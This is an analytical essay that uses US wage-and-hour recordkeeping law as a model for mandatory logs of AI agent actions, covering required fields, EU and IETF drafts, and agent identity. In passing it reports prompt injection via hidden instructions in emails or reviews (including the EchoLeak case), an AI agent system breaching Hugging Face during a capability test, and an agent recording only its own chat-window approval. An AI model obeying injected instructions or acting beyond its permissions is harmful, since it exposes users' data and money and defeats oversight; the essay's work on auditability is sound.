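# Wage and hour recordkeeping law as a precedent for mandatory logs of AI agent actions

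## Wage records, AI agents and their logs

The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 (FLSA) is the US federal law on minimum wage, overtime and child labor. It also requires employers to record employees' hours and pay, keep those records for two or three years, and produce them when a labor inspector asks. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and then acts on other systems for a person or organization, such as by sending an email, editing a file or moving money. Governments have started to write rules that call for logs of what AI systems do. Anyone drafting such a rule must decide what goes into the log, who holds it and for how long, and what happens if it is missing or false. American wage law has dealt with the same problems for almost ninety years, but its solutions developed around people who work by the hour, and it is an open question how many of them suit software.

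### What the FLSA requires

When Congress passed the Fair Labor Standards Act (FLSA), it also created the Wage and Hour Division, the part of the Department of Labor that enforces the Act, according to the Department's *Wage and Hour Division Historical Summary*. The Act requires employers to pay most employees at least the minimum wage for every hour of work, and at least one and a half times their regular rate for every hour beyond 40 in a week.

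Nobody can check compliance with either rule from a paycheck alone. A warehouse worker on $15 an hour might get $600 before tax for a week. That is the right pay for 40 hours, but it is $135 short for 46, because the employer owes $22.50 for each of the six extra hours. Pay usually leaves a record in a bank account or on a check stub, but hours leave none unless somebody writes them down at the time, and an inspector who arrives a year later will learn little from people's memories. The Division recovered a total of more than $259 million in fiscal 2025, according to Gizzo's testimony to the House Education and Workforce Committee.

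Section 11(c) of the Act, which appears in the U.S. Code under the heading *Collection of data* (2024), requires every employer subject to the Act to "make, keep, and preserve" records of its employees and of their "wages, hours, and other conditions and practices of employment". The word "make" matters because a duty only to preserve would cover just the records an employer happened to create, and a dishonest employer would do best to create none.

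Section 11(c) leaves it to the Administrator of the Wage and Hour Division to set, by regulation or order, what the records must contain and how many years employers must keep them. The Administrator can also require employers to submit reports drawn from those records. These requirements must be "necessary or appropriate for the enforcement" of the Act, which ties them to its wage, hour and child labor rules. Since 1938, Congress has added only one sentence to the subsection, a 1985 exception for the hours of certain substitute work, while employers have moved from punch clocks to phone apps.

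Part 516 of the federal labor regulations (available online in the eCFR) specifies the information employers must record but not the form of the records. The Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #21* (2008) summarizes that information as fourteen basic items and explains that employers may track hours by any method that produces complete and accurate records. They can use a time clock, appoint a timekeeper or have workers write down their own times.

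The same fact sheet includes a sample timesheet, which helps show how a record is made and later checked. On Monday a worker writes that she started at 8:00, left for lunch at 12:02, came back at 1:00 and finished at 5:03. She worked 8 hours and 5 minutes, but the employer enters 8 hours, a rounding that the regulations permit. The employer then adds up the week, applies her rate, pays her, and stores the sheet at the workplace or in a central records office. When an inspector from the Division later visits, Section 11(a) of the Act allows the inspector to enter, read and copy the records, and question the worker. The inspector may also ask the employer to redo the sums. Because the sheet shows the clock times next to the total, the inspector can see the five-minute difference and judge whether the rounding was fair.

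### AI agents and what their logs hold

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), an influential early paper on agent records, treated being an agent as a matter of degree. An image classifier, which only labels pictures, is low on the scale, while a language model that can plan and book a holiday is high. In practice, the difference is access to tools, meaning outside systems such as a flight-booking site, a company database or a payment service. A tool call is a request that the agent sends to one of these systems.

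An activity log is a time-ordered record of an agent's inputs, outputs and actions. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes what a full log should contain. It should include the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, and whatever the agent read while working, such as web pages and replies from tools. It should also include the reasoning trace, which is the text a model writes while working out what to do, as well as the agent's actions and final answers. The log should also cover the inputs and outputs of the scaffolding, the ordinary code that usually surrounds the model, filtering text and passing requests to tools. Each entry should carry a timestamp and identifiers for the session, the anonymized user and the component of the system.

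Here is an invented log, much tidier than a real one, of an online shop's agent dealing with a cracked kettle.

| Time | Entry | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:07 | Session data | Agent "returns-2", model version, customer C-5518 |
| 14:02:07 | Standing instruction | Refund up to $100 without approval, within 30 days of delivery |
| 14:02:09 | User input | Kettle from order 20417 arrived cracked; customer wants a refund |
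| 14:02:11 | Reasoning trace | Check price and delivery date before paying |
| 14:02:12 | Tool call | Order database: look up order 20417 |
| 14:02:13 | Tool result | Kettle, $48.00, delivered nine days ago, no earlier refund |
| 14:02:15 | Reasoning trace | Under $100 and within 30 days, so no approval needed |
| 14:02:16 | Tool call | Payment service: refund $48.00 to original card |
| 14:02:18 | Tool result | Refund accepted, reference R-90031 |
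| 14:02:19 | Output | Confirmation to customer |

Only one of these lines records a payment. A log containing only that line would give the amount and the time, which the payment service already has. A reader needs the other lines to tell whether the agent had permission to pay, what it had found out about the order, and which version of the software was running. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls logging especially critical for agents because readers must be able to reconstruct a whole chain of decisions and actions from the log, including any work that one agent hands to another, whereas a record of the output might be enough for a simpler system.

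Developers already keep logs, mostly to find bugs, but these logs do not automatically serve as evidence. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026), a practitioner's study of agents in regulated finance, judged the logs from most agent frameworks good enough for debugging. In a live deployment, however, every framework needed additional tooling to produce a record of each decision that would support the explanation a US lender owes a rejected applicant. This was less of a problem for timesheets, because the employer needs the hours to run the payroll and the inspector needs the same hours.

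Two companies may be involved in the kettle refund. The provider develops the AI system and supplies it to others. The deployer is the person or organization that uses the agent under its own authority, here the shop. The provider decides what the software can log, but the shop may hold the files. The EU's AI Act divides the duties accordingly, and *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* describes the combined effect as a design requirement for the provider and a retention requirement for the deployer. Under the FLSA, by contrast, the employer both makes and keeps the records.

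Sources use these terms differently. Chan and colleagues use "deployer" for whoever operates an AI system and serves it to users, such as Microsoft, which put OpenAI's models into its own products. Under the AI Act, a business that uses such a product for its own work is also a deployer.

### Where the idea of agent logs came from

Chan and colleagues presented their paper at a conference in Rio de Janeiro in June 2024. They worried that an agent without a person supervising each step could take several serious actions in quick succession before anyone noticed. They assessed three remedies: identifiers that show when an agent is involved in an interaction, real-time monitoring, and activity logs that investigators could use afterwards to find out what happened and who was responsible. Popular frameworks for building agents already logged some actions, and earlier researchers had studied how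 to monitor AI services for misuse. The paper added an account of how logs could address the particular risks of agents. Chan and colleagues did not call for immediate implementation, partly because a detailed log of an agent's actions often also records in detail what its user does.

Chan and colleagues discuss precedents only briefly. They observe that logs are common practice in many domains and cite US rules on lenders' records, flight data and cockpit voice recorders, and the records of securities brokers and dealers, along with ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for information security. They do not develop any of these as a model, and the examples serve different purposes. Investigators use a flight recorder after an accident, while a bank examiner can read a lender's files even when nothing has gone wrong, to check whether the lender followed the rules. Wage records work like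 the lender's files. Chan and colleagues describe agent logs as mainly for use after an incident, which makes them closer to flight recorders, although they also expect auditors and researchers to use the logs.

The paper cites employment as an example of how people monitor work they delegate, since employers supervise staff and hold performance reviews. FLSA records, by contrast, exist so that the government can monitor employers. They are the more useful comparison for a law on agent logs, because the conduct in question is that of the company that set the agent to work.

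No published argument for agent logs appears to take the FLSA as its model. The closest is Shaw's proposal in *Department of Labor*, a chapter of a Center for American Progress report on AI. The chapter suggests that the Labor Department use section 11(c) to make employers keep legible records of wage decisions by automated systems and report on them periodically. That would extend the Act to a new kind of payroll software, but not to an agent that issues refunds or deletes files, because those acts are not "conditions and practices of employment".

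Shaw's proposal belongs to a separate debate about how the FLSA applies when employers use AI to manage people. *Wage Against the Machine* (Kelley, 2023) surveyed such uses, including payroll, scheduling, timekeeping and employee monitoring. The Wage and Hour Division gave its view in April 2024, in a bulletin from its Administrator to field staff. *Artificial Intelligence and Automated Systems in the Workplace* (Looman, 2024) warned that software that counts keystrokes cannot determine whether someone was working, and that a program that fills in time entries from past habits may deduct a lunch break the worker skipped. The employer remains responsible for keeping an accurate record, whatever the software does.

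The Department of Labor's *Field Assistance Bulletins* list marks the bulletin as withdrawn, because a presidential order of January 20, 2025 revoked the earlier executive order behind it. The duties it described still apply because they come from the statute and the regulations. In any case, a timesheet records what a person did, even when AI fills it in, while an activity log records what the agent did.

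### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 shows some of what investigators can and can't learn from a log. On July 16, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of the company's production infrastructure and reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruder had tampered with public models or datasets.

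Its investigators had a log of the attacker's actions with more than 17,000 events. They used AI agents to analyze it, and within hours rather than the usual days they had a timeline and a map of the affected credentials, and could tell real damage from decoy activity. They did not know which AI model was behind the attack.

On July 21 OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had caused the intrusion during an internal test of their cyber capabilities. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), published on August 26, gives a fuller account. OpenAI had linked its agents to the incident on July 20 and notified Hugging Face. It then reviewed the models' reasoning traces, actions and final outputs to find out why they had behaved as they did.

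Hugging Face, the victim, had a long list of actions, but OpenAI, the operator, had the records that explained them. This is similar to the position of an underpaid worker, who has her paycheck while her employer has the time records. The comparison is limited, because Hugging Face had a far better record of its own than most workers do, and OpenAI came forward within a day of making the connection.

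### The laws so far

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for such systems. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* notes that China's cybersecurity standards committee calls on operators of large-model services to keep operational logs. In the United States, the Stop Rogue AI Act is only a proposal.

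The European duty may not apply directly to a trading agent because, as *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) points out, algorithmic trading is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The shop's refund agent would probably fall outside the duty too. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) compared the Act and several other laws and standards and found that they call for logs without defining a format for an agent's session.

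## What has to be written down

Wage law is more specific than the AI laws about what a record must contain. Section 516.2(a) of the federal regulations, in the eCFR's *Records to Be Kept by Employers*, lists twelve numbered items that an employer must record for every employee entitled to the minimum wage and overtime. (The Department of Labor's fact sheet lists fourteen because it splits two of them.) From these records, an inspector who wasn't at the workplace that week can calculate what the employer owed and compare it with what the employer paid.

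### Recomputing a week's pay

For example, a warehouse packer on $18 an hour might work nine hours a day from Monday to Thursday and eight on Friday, 44 in all. She is due $828, made up of 40 × $18 = $720 for the first 40 hours and 4 × $27 = $108 for the four overtime hours. Her employer pays her 44 × $18 = $792, which is $36 too little. The table lists each item in the record for her week and what an inspector could not check without it.

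| Item | Entry for the week | What an inspector cannot check without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Full name, and any number that stands in for it on time or pay records | R. Ortiz, no. 117 | Whether the 44 hours belong to one person or to two part-timers with 22 hours each and no overtime |
| 2. Home address | 12 Mill Street, with zip code | Nothing in the sum, but the inspector may not be able to find her for an interview or send her back pay |
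| 3. Date of birth, if under 19 | Blank (she is 34) | Whether the child labor rules apply |
| 4. Sex and occupation | F, packer | Whether men in the same job earn more |
| 5. Day and time the workweek begins | Monday, midnight | Which hours belong to which week |
| 6. Regular hourly rate, basis of pay, and payments left out of the rate | $18, hourly, none | What an hour of overtime should cost |
| 7. Hours each workday and each workweek | 9, 9, 9, 9, 8; total 44 | Whether she worked overtime |
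| 8. Straight-time earnings | $792 | Whether the employer paid the base rate for every hour |
| 9. Premium pay for overtime | $0 | Whether the employer ignored overtime or miscounted it |
| 10. Additions and deductions | None | Whether $792 is really $828 less $36 for purchases from the employer |
| 11. Total wages paid | $792 | Whether there is a shortfall |
| 12. Date of payment and period covered | November 20, for November 9–15 | Which week's work the payment was for |

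The hours matter most. Without them there is no case, because $792 is the correct pay for 42 hours and 40 minutes. A total for a two-week pay period would not be enough either, because 44 hours one week and 36 the next add up to 80, the same as two 40-hour weeks.

The start of the workweek matters because an employer who could move it at will could make overtime disappear. Suppose an employee works 44 hours in a week that starts on Monday, 18 of them on Monday and Tuesday, and is on leave the weeks before and after. If the workweek started on Wednesday instead, those 18 hours would fall in one workweek and the other 26 in the next, so neither would pass the 40-hour threshold for overtime.

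Item 6 covers more than the hourly rate. Overtime pay depends on the "regular rate", which includes most pay for work but excludes some payments, such as gifts. A $44 production bonus would raise her regular rate from $18 to $19 and the premium for her four overtime hours from $36 to $38. A $44 holiday gift would change neither. The employer has to record the amount and nature of each excluded payment, so an inspector can challenge a "gift" that was really a bonus.

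Items 8 and 9 are partly redundant, since they can be calculated from hours and rate, but they make the mistake easy to find. The regulation counts the basic $18 for all 44 hours as straight-time earnings and only the extra $9 per overtime hour as premium pay. A correct record would therefore show $792 in straight-time earnings and $36 in premium pay, but this employer recorded the $792 and no premium pay.

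The list of required records leaves out what the worker packed, how fast she worked and why her manager kept her late. It can be this short because Congress first made rules that can be checked mostly by arithmetic, and regulators then required the numbers needed for the calculations. A legislature that wants an equally short list for AI agents would first have to decide which rule the log should check.

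### Form, schedules and exempt staff

Section 516.1 leaves the form of the records open. An employer can use a ledger, a spreadsheet or microfilm, as long as the copies are clear and carry a date or pay period, and the employer supplies transcriptions on request. A law on agent logs could likewise list the facts to be recorded and let companies choose the file format, so that the statute wouldn't be tied to today's software. But while an investigator can read almost any timesheet, reading agent logs from forty companies might require forty programs. A compromise based on the transcription duty would let companies log in any format, as long as they could export the required facts in a common one when an investigator asked.

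For employees on fixed schedules, section 516.2(c) lets the employer record the schedule instead of the hours worked. In a week when the employee keeps to the schedule, the employer must still confirm, with a check mark or a statement, that she actually worked those hours. In any other week, the employer must record the exact hours for each day.

An agent log on this pattern would hold the agent's instructions and permissions once, a confirmation for each ordinary run, and full detail when a run departed from the plan. That could save a lot of storage for an agent that handles thousands of similar returns. But it is hard to decide what counts as a departure. When a packer stays late, both she and her supervisor know it. *Agentic process evidence* points out that an agent can take a different path each time it gets the same request. And if the agent's own software adds the check mark, the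 system is vouching for its own conduct. Recording by exception seems safe only where something else enforces the plan, such as a payment service that rejects any refund over $100.

Section 516.3 requires fewer records for executives, administrators, professionals and outside sales staff who are exempt from the minimum wage and overtime rules. Employers can leave out items 6 to 10, which include hours, but must record the basis of pay in enough detail to calculate each person's total pay for the period. Some narrower exemptions replace the omitted items with others. For certain retail staff paid on commission, section 516.16 lets employers omit several items but requires them to keep the pay agreement and list commissions separately from other earnings. This exemption applies only if commissions make up more than half of the person's pay, so an inspector can use the separate figures to check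 whether it applies.

The equivalent for agents would be a short log for those that can only read and summarize, and a full one for those that can pay, delete or send. But under the wage rules, an employer who wrongly treats a packer as an executive may lack the record of hours she would need to prove her claim. Similarly, a company that wrongly described its agent as read-only would lack a log of what the agent changed. The short log should therefore at least include the permissions the agent actually had, as the commission records include the pay agreement.

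### Was the refund authorized?

The same method works for the online shop's returns agent, which may refund up to $100 without approval within 30 days of delivery. Suppose it refunds $130 for a coffee machine. That is $30 over the limit, so somebody had to approve it. To decide whether the refund was authorized, an inspector would need these facts:

- Who instructed the agent, and to do what. Otherwise a refund that the customer requested looks the same as one that a fraudster prompted by hiding an instruction in an email.
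- The limit in force at that moment. If the shop raised it to $150 the next morning, its current settings would make the refund look proper.
- The tool call, with the amount and the recipient. The amount shows that the refund needed approval, and the recipient shows whether the money went back to the card that paid.
- The price and delivery date the agent found, since the permission depended on both.
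- The approval, including who gave it, when, and for what amount and recipient.
- The result. The payment service may have declined the request, or paid twice after the agent tried again.
- The time of each step, because an approval that came after the payment authorized nothing.
- The model and software version.

The agent's version is less important than the other details. An inspector can usually decide whether the refund was authorized without knowing the version, much as she can calculate wages without knowing a worker's home address. It would be essential if the shop had given the permission to only one version. The version is also useful later, because if one version ignores the limit, the shop has to find every other refund that version made.

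The refund limit has no close counterpart in the wage record. The statute sets the 40-hour overtime threshold and the multiplier of one and a half, so any inspector can look them up. The shop sets the refund limit and can change it quickly, so unless someone logs the limit, an inspector has no rule to check the refund against. The limit also needs a unit, just as overtime needs a workweek. Two $65 refunds for the same coffee machine are each under $100, but together they may break the limit, depending on whether it applies per refund, per order or per day.

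The list does not include the agent's reasoning trace. The trace might help explain the refund, but it raises questions about reliability and personal data that a timesheet hardly raises.

### Article 12 and the AIMS draft

The EU's AI Act mostly states the purposes logs must serve instead of listing the events and details they must record. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires the logs of high-risk systems to capture events relevant to three purposes: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or may have undergone a substantial modification, helping the provider monitor the product after sale, and helping the deployer monitor it in use.

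The Act makes one exception, for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. There the log must include at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. Another article of the Act generally forbids acting on a match until two people have separately confirmed it, and recording their identities helps an inspector check that they did. This is very close to the wage method, because the rule has a yes-or-no test and the log must include the fact needed to apply it.

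Technical standards may specify the rest. Zhao (2026) reports in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that an international standard on AI system logging had reached its final draft by September 2026 and that a European one was awaiting approval.

One draft internet standard does name fields for agents. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, set out how agents should prove who they are and what they may do. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has since adopted the draft, now called AIMS. The July text, the IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), requires each audit event to record at least seven things:

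- the agent's authenticated identifier
- the user or system it acts for, if any
- the tool or resource
- the action requested and the decision to allow or refuse it
- a timestamp and an identifier that links related requests
- any risk assessment behind the decision
- any later revocation or remedy, and its cause

The seven fields do not include the action's arguments, the details that determine its effect. Zhao gives the recipient of an email as an example. The shop's minimum record would show that agent "returns-2", acting for a named customer, asked the payment service for a refund and received permission at 14:02:16. A $48 refund to the customer's card and a $4,800 refund to a stranger's could produce identical entries.

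These are only minimum fields in a text about identity and permission, and AIMS also recommends that operators be able to reconstruct the whole chain of an agent's task. An investigator may be able to use the linking identifier to find the payment service's own records, which do contain the amount. A companion IETF draft would tie each authorization to a digest, a short code computed from the request the agent actually sent. An investigator could use the digest to confirm that a request produced later is the same one, but would still have to get the request from another source.

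*Agentic process evidence*, a proposal by staff of the software company JFrog, comes closer to the refund list. It still matches the list only loosely, because it was designed mainly for agents that write code.

| Fact about the refund | Article 12, general rule | AIMS minimum | *Agentic process evidence* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who instructed the agent | Not named | User or system, if any | Accountable owner mandatory; prompts in the session log |
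| Limit in force | Not named | Not named | Policies optional |
| Amount and recipient | Not named | Action only | In tool-call events |
| Approval | Not named | Decision to allow or refuse | Human reviewers optional |
| Model and software version | Not named | Not named | Version of the surrounding software mandatory, model optional |
| Result | Not named | Not named | Mandatory for the process as a whole |
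| Time | Not named | Mandatory | Mandatory |

The approval field needs particular care. Zhao constructs a teaching case about a firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the server that issues permissions recorded a user approving the recipient and attachment before the agent sent it, and the mail gateway's record matches. For another, the agent's log contains only a confirmation in its own chat window, and the server has no matching permission. The firm's policy required one, so the second email broke the policy even though somebody apparently clicked "yes". A law that required only an "approval" field would accept both entries.

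### When a log supports no finding

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) generalizes from this kind of gap, arguing that a log can meet a duty to record and still be useless for establishing the fact that matters in law. Suppose a regulator has a record E and wants to settle a yes-or-no question D about particular events. E answers D only if some procedure f, applied to E, reliably gives the true answer. No such procedure exists if the same record could result from two situations, one where the answer is yes and one where it is no.

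Janssen argues that a record needs two features to pass this test. The first is typing, which connects an event to a legal category, such as "protected data" or "external channel". The second is the relation on which the answer depends, for instance that one piece of information derives from another, or that a permission was valid when the agent used it. His main example is an information barrier in a financial firm. Agent A is allowed to read files about a confidential deal, and agent B is allowed to send messages to the trading desk. A log shows that both acted with permission. The barrier failed only if something A read ended up in B's message, and the log doesn't link the two.

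Janssen's proof is sound but a little too easy. He defines a "bare" log as one without types or relations, picks four questions that depend on types or relations, and concludes that no one can answer them from a bare log. Whether this matters in practice depends on how bare real logs are, and he concedes that the criterion may be trivial if deployed logs already contain what it requires. He has planned an experiment in which three expert panels judge the same cases, one with action logs alone, one with links between events added, and one with both links and legal types. If the first panel does as well as the third on questions about relations, the criterion is false or trivial for that setting. He has not yet reported results.

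Wage records support Janssen's view on relations more than his view on types. The items in section 516.2(a) link hours to a person, a week and a payment, and the pay calculation fails without those links. Employers also label entries, as "overtime" or "gift" for example, but disputes are often about those labels, and an inspector needs the underlying facts to correct them. In the coffee machine example, an entry marked "authorized refund" is likewise less useful than the amount, the limit and the approval, from which a reader can work out the label. Janssen allows for a "functionally equivalent form" of typing, which may cover this. A drafter would still do better to require the facts and the links between them than to require companies to classify their own conduct.

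A bare log might also fail to satisfy Article 12. Janssen says only that it may satisfy part of the duty. The article requires traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, and a court could decide that a log falls short if nobody can trace anything from it. Janssen relies more on the Act's separate requirement of human oversight, since a company can hardly use a log that shows only what the agent did to prove that a person was able to intervene.

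His criterion leaves out questions about patterns, such as whether an agent refuses refunds to one group of customers more often than another. Wage law does allow for one such question. The twelve items include the employee's sex because the equal pay rules require comparisons between workers.

### What investigators need

Finding out why an agent did something takes much more information than finding out whether it was allowed to. Ezell and colleagues start with the possible causes of an incident and identify the records that would reveal them. They group the causes into faults in how the developer built the system, conditions in which the agent was working, and errors in how it handled the task. They conclude that investigators need documents about the system and information about the tools, as well as activity logs.

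The system documents include the exact version, a history of changes, and settings such as the random seed, which investigators may need to re-run the incident. The tool information includes how the agent got access to each tool and the tool's state, such as the contents of a shopping cart before and after the agent used it. Ordinary logs omit some of this information. For example, if an agent uses a web browser and its log consists of screenshots, the log may not show whether the agent or the user accepted a website's data policy in an earlier session.

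EchoLeak, a vulnerability that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, illustrates the difference. A malicious email with hidden instructions could make Copilot disclose private information even if the user did nothing. Microsoft fixed it, but Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether the model had mistaken the hidden text for the user's request or had recognized it as malicious and obeyed anyway. To find out, they would want the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs, the reasoning traces and the history of Copilot's defenses.

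For the returns agent, the refund list would show that it paid $130 without approval, but not that it did so because of an instruction hidden in a product review. Wage inspectors rarely face this problem, since an employer's motive makes no difference to the $36, and they can question people to learn more. Under Ezell and colleagues' proposal, an incident report could contain a redacted log and basic facts about the system and its tools, while the company keeps the complete log for investigators who ask.

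### Which AI material counts as a record

Recordkeeping rules already apply to some AI material, but usually because of how people use it. The National Archives and Records Administration oversees recordkeeping by US federal agencies. According to its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026), using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. Whether the material counts as a record depends on, for example, whether the agency relied on it for a decision, used it in official business, shared it or took it into its own systems.

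Under this test, the same text can be a record in one situation and not in another. An AI-written meeting summary is likely to be a record if staff circulate it. A query log is likely to be a record if the agency captures it and uses it in an investigation, but NARA would probably treat the same log as a personal file if an employee switched it on only as a memory aid for herself. Material on a third-party platform such as ChatGPT or Claude does not necessarily count as received by the agency until someone downloads or otherwise captures it.

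That makes sense for drafts and notes but would work badly for agents. Nobody relies on an agent's log until something goes wrong, and by then an agency that regarded it as a non-record may have deleted it. The FLSA's duty to make records avoids this problem. But NARA's factors include legal obligations to retain material, so a separate law on agent logs would settle the question for agencies. The guidance also concentrates on other uses of AI, listing five common ones: research questions, summaries, first drafts, meeting transcripts and revisions. NARA says it may issue more guidance as new uses emerge.

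The requirements for financial firms are less settled. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerages, had no retention rules specific to AI as of August 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026). Their existing rules generally apply whether a person or an AI system did the work. These rules are fairly clear for chatbots. A chatbot's output may count as correspondence, a retail communication or an institutional communication, depending on who receives it, and each category has its own review and retention duties, according to Plyler's *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms' Use of GenAI* (2025).

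Agents that work inside the firm are harder to classify. In *AI compliance*, a discussion among lawyers and a compliance specialist, Diana, Craparo and colleagues (2026) agreed that firms would struggle to justify not capturing a customer's exchange with a chatbot, but for internal agents their answer was "it depends". Output that serves as evidence of a compliance process may be a record, while a draft that somebody edits and saves elsewhere may not. Some firms keep the material longer in their ordinary office software in case a regulator later wants it. Part of the difficulty is that rules on communications cover what a system writes to people, and an agent that changes an account setting overnight may not write to anyone.

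FINRA has suggested logging agents' actions but has not required it. Its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) mentioned storing prompts and outputs, tracking model versions and considering how to track agents' actions. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the next edition, published on December 7, 2026, warned of agents' "limited auditability" and suggested detailed activity logs. The SEC may change the underlying rules, since Law360's *SEC's 2026 Agenda Eyes Exec Comp, Recordkeeping Reforms* lists brokers' recordkeeping among the possible subjects of new rules.

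### Material actions as a threshold

An agent logging law could stay manageable by covering only "material actions", those with a significant effect on somebody or something outside the agent. FINRA's latest suggestions imply a rough version of this limit, since they would keep agents out of systems for trading, payments and account changes. Zhao proposes a second, independent record for each class of "consequential action".

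Limiting mandatory logs to agent actions above a certain size would be a mistake. Wage law makes employers record every workday's hours because overtime depends on a total, and an employer who could skip short shifts could hide overtime. Similarly, a law that required logs only for payments over $100 would miss a hundred wrongful refunds of $48, which total $4,800. It would be safer to define material actions by kind: moving money, deleting or disclosing data, changing permissions, and entering into a contract. Refusals should be logged too, because an agent that wrongly denies a refund or a loan affects someone without calling any tool.

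Even then, the threshold should not determine which log entries the company keeps. In Janssen's example, the message to the trading desk might count as material and reading a file probably would not, yet without a record of the reading nobody could tell that the barrier had failed. The agent's software could keep a full log of each session for a short time, and retain the whole log for longer if the session included a material action. That would catch a single agent that reads a file and then sends a message in the same session. To catch a case where one agent reads the file and another sends the message a week later, the company would also need a basic record of which confidential sources each agent had opened.

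## How an agent's log differs from an employee's record

### Which agent did it?

Employee no. 117 in the packer's pay record is one woman. She can't work in two warehouses at once, she will be the same person next week, and a colleague who finishes her shift has his own number. Inspectors rely on these facts. For example, they know a time record is wrong if it puts no. 117 in two places at 3 p.m. on a Tuesday.

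Unlike an employee, the shop's returns agent can run as many copies at once. The shop might run 300 copies of "returns-2" in December, so overlapping entries under that name would be normal. The provider might also replace the model overnight, and the next morning's copies might treat a cracked kettle differently. A copy might also pass the payment to another agent. Suppose a customer receives two $65 refunds for one coffee machine within a minute. If the log records only the name "returns-2", nobody can tell whether one copy paid twice after an error or two copies each paid once because neither could see the other's work. The shop needs to know which happened because the two faults require different fixes.

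A logging law therefore has to define what counts as one agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends identifiers that distinguish individual running copies, called instances, and not just agent types or models. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, want the identity record to cover the operator, whoever authorized the work, the available tools, and the scope and duration of the permission. They also treat a new tool as a reason to approve the agent again, since an agent approved to read a calendar poses a different risk once it can make payments.

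For the double refund, a workable identifier would have five parts:

- the company answerable for the agent
- the agent's name and the running copy, such as returns-2, copy 147
- the version of the model, its instructions and its list of tools at that moment
- the person or policy that authorized the task, and within what limits
- the agent and copy that handed over the task, or an explicit "none"

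The last part is the hardest to get right. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives an example in which agent A passes a task to agent B, which uses a third-party add-on to fetch sensitive data from an outside service. The log records B's request but not that A started the task. *SARC* (2026) says a coordinating agent's log should record, for every agent it directs, the full details of who acted, for whom and with what authority, because a summary such as "the agent decided X" omits them.

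Investigators can't always work out the missing link afterwards. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) points out that two different sets of permissions can produce the same sequence of events. Adding a shared task number to each entry helps only if there are rules about who may issue the numbers. When the number is missing, a reader can't tell whether nobody delegated the task or the software failed to record the number, which is why the list above specifies an explicit "none".

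Agent logs can also misidentify who acted. When an agent acts for a user, many systems log the action exactly as if the user had taken it, as *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) notes. This is like letting a warehouse supervisor clock in under the packer's number. The paper proposes a credential that identifies the person and the agent separately. In a February concept paper, the US standards agency NIST (2026) asked for public comment on agent identification and auditing. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* describes a plan to adapt existing identity standards, so a legislature may eventually be able to refer to one instead of writing its own.

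Identifiers don't help with agents that the company doesn't know about. Surapani and colleagues call these "shadow agents", which are scripts and assistants that employees set up with shared keys or their own access. They are like workers who are paid in cash and left off the payroll. A logging law would need to require companies to list the agents they use, because otherwise the easiest way to avoid logging an agent would be to leave it unregistered.

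### Four hours of reading

The packer's record for a week has twelve items, and an inspector can check the arithmetic in a few minutes. An agent's log can be far longer. *Interlock* (2026) reports that 32,370 completed runs of agents on long tasks averaged about 84,000 tokens of text and 42 tool calls each, and that one run in twenty exceeded 171,000 tokens. A token is the unit of text a model processes, roughly three-quarters of an English word. *SearchAuditor* (2026) found similar lengths in 1,243 runs of agents that search the web.

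| Record | Entries | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| Packer's pay, one week | 12 items | Under 100 words |
| Kettle refund | 10 lines | About 100 words |
| Average web-search run, *SearchAuditor* | 73 messages, including 37 tool calls | 49,000 words |
| Average long task, *Interlock* | 28 turns by the agent, with 42 tool calls | 63,000 words |

Reading the average *Interlock* run at 250 words a minute would take more than four hours. Researchers chose these test tasks for their length, and many agents in shops and offices do much less, though some agents do much more. One of the longest sessions in *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), which tested agents on long coding sessions with a simulated user, took over 1,000 steps.

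Storing this much text is cheap. The average *Interlock* run would take up about a third of a megabyte, so a company with a thousand such runs a day would accumulate some 120 gigabytes a year, which fits on a laptop. Screenshots would add a lot. The main difficulty is reading the logs. No inspectorate could read the equivalent of a thousand short novels a day, so a company could leave a violation unconcealed in its logs and rely on nobody finding it.

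Inspectors would have to sample the runs or use software to search them, as Hugging Face did when it used AI agents to go through its 17,000 events. Wage law requires employers to record weekly totals as well as daily hours, so an inspector can spot a suspicious week before looking at the days. A logging law could similarly require an index that lists each payment, deletion and outgoing message on its own line, with a pointer to the full log. An inspector could then sort refunds by size or add them up by customer without reading any conversations.

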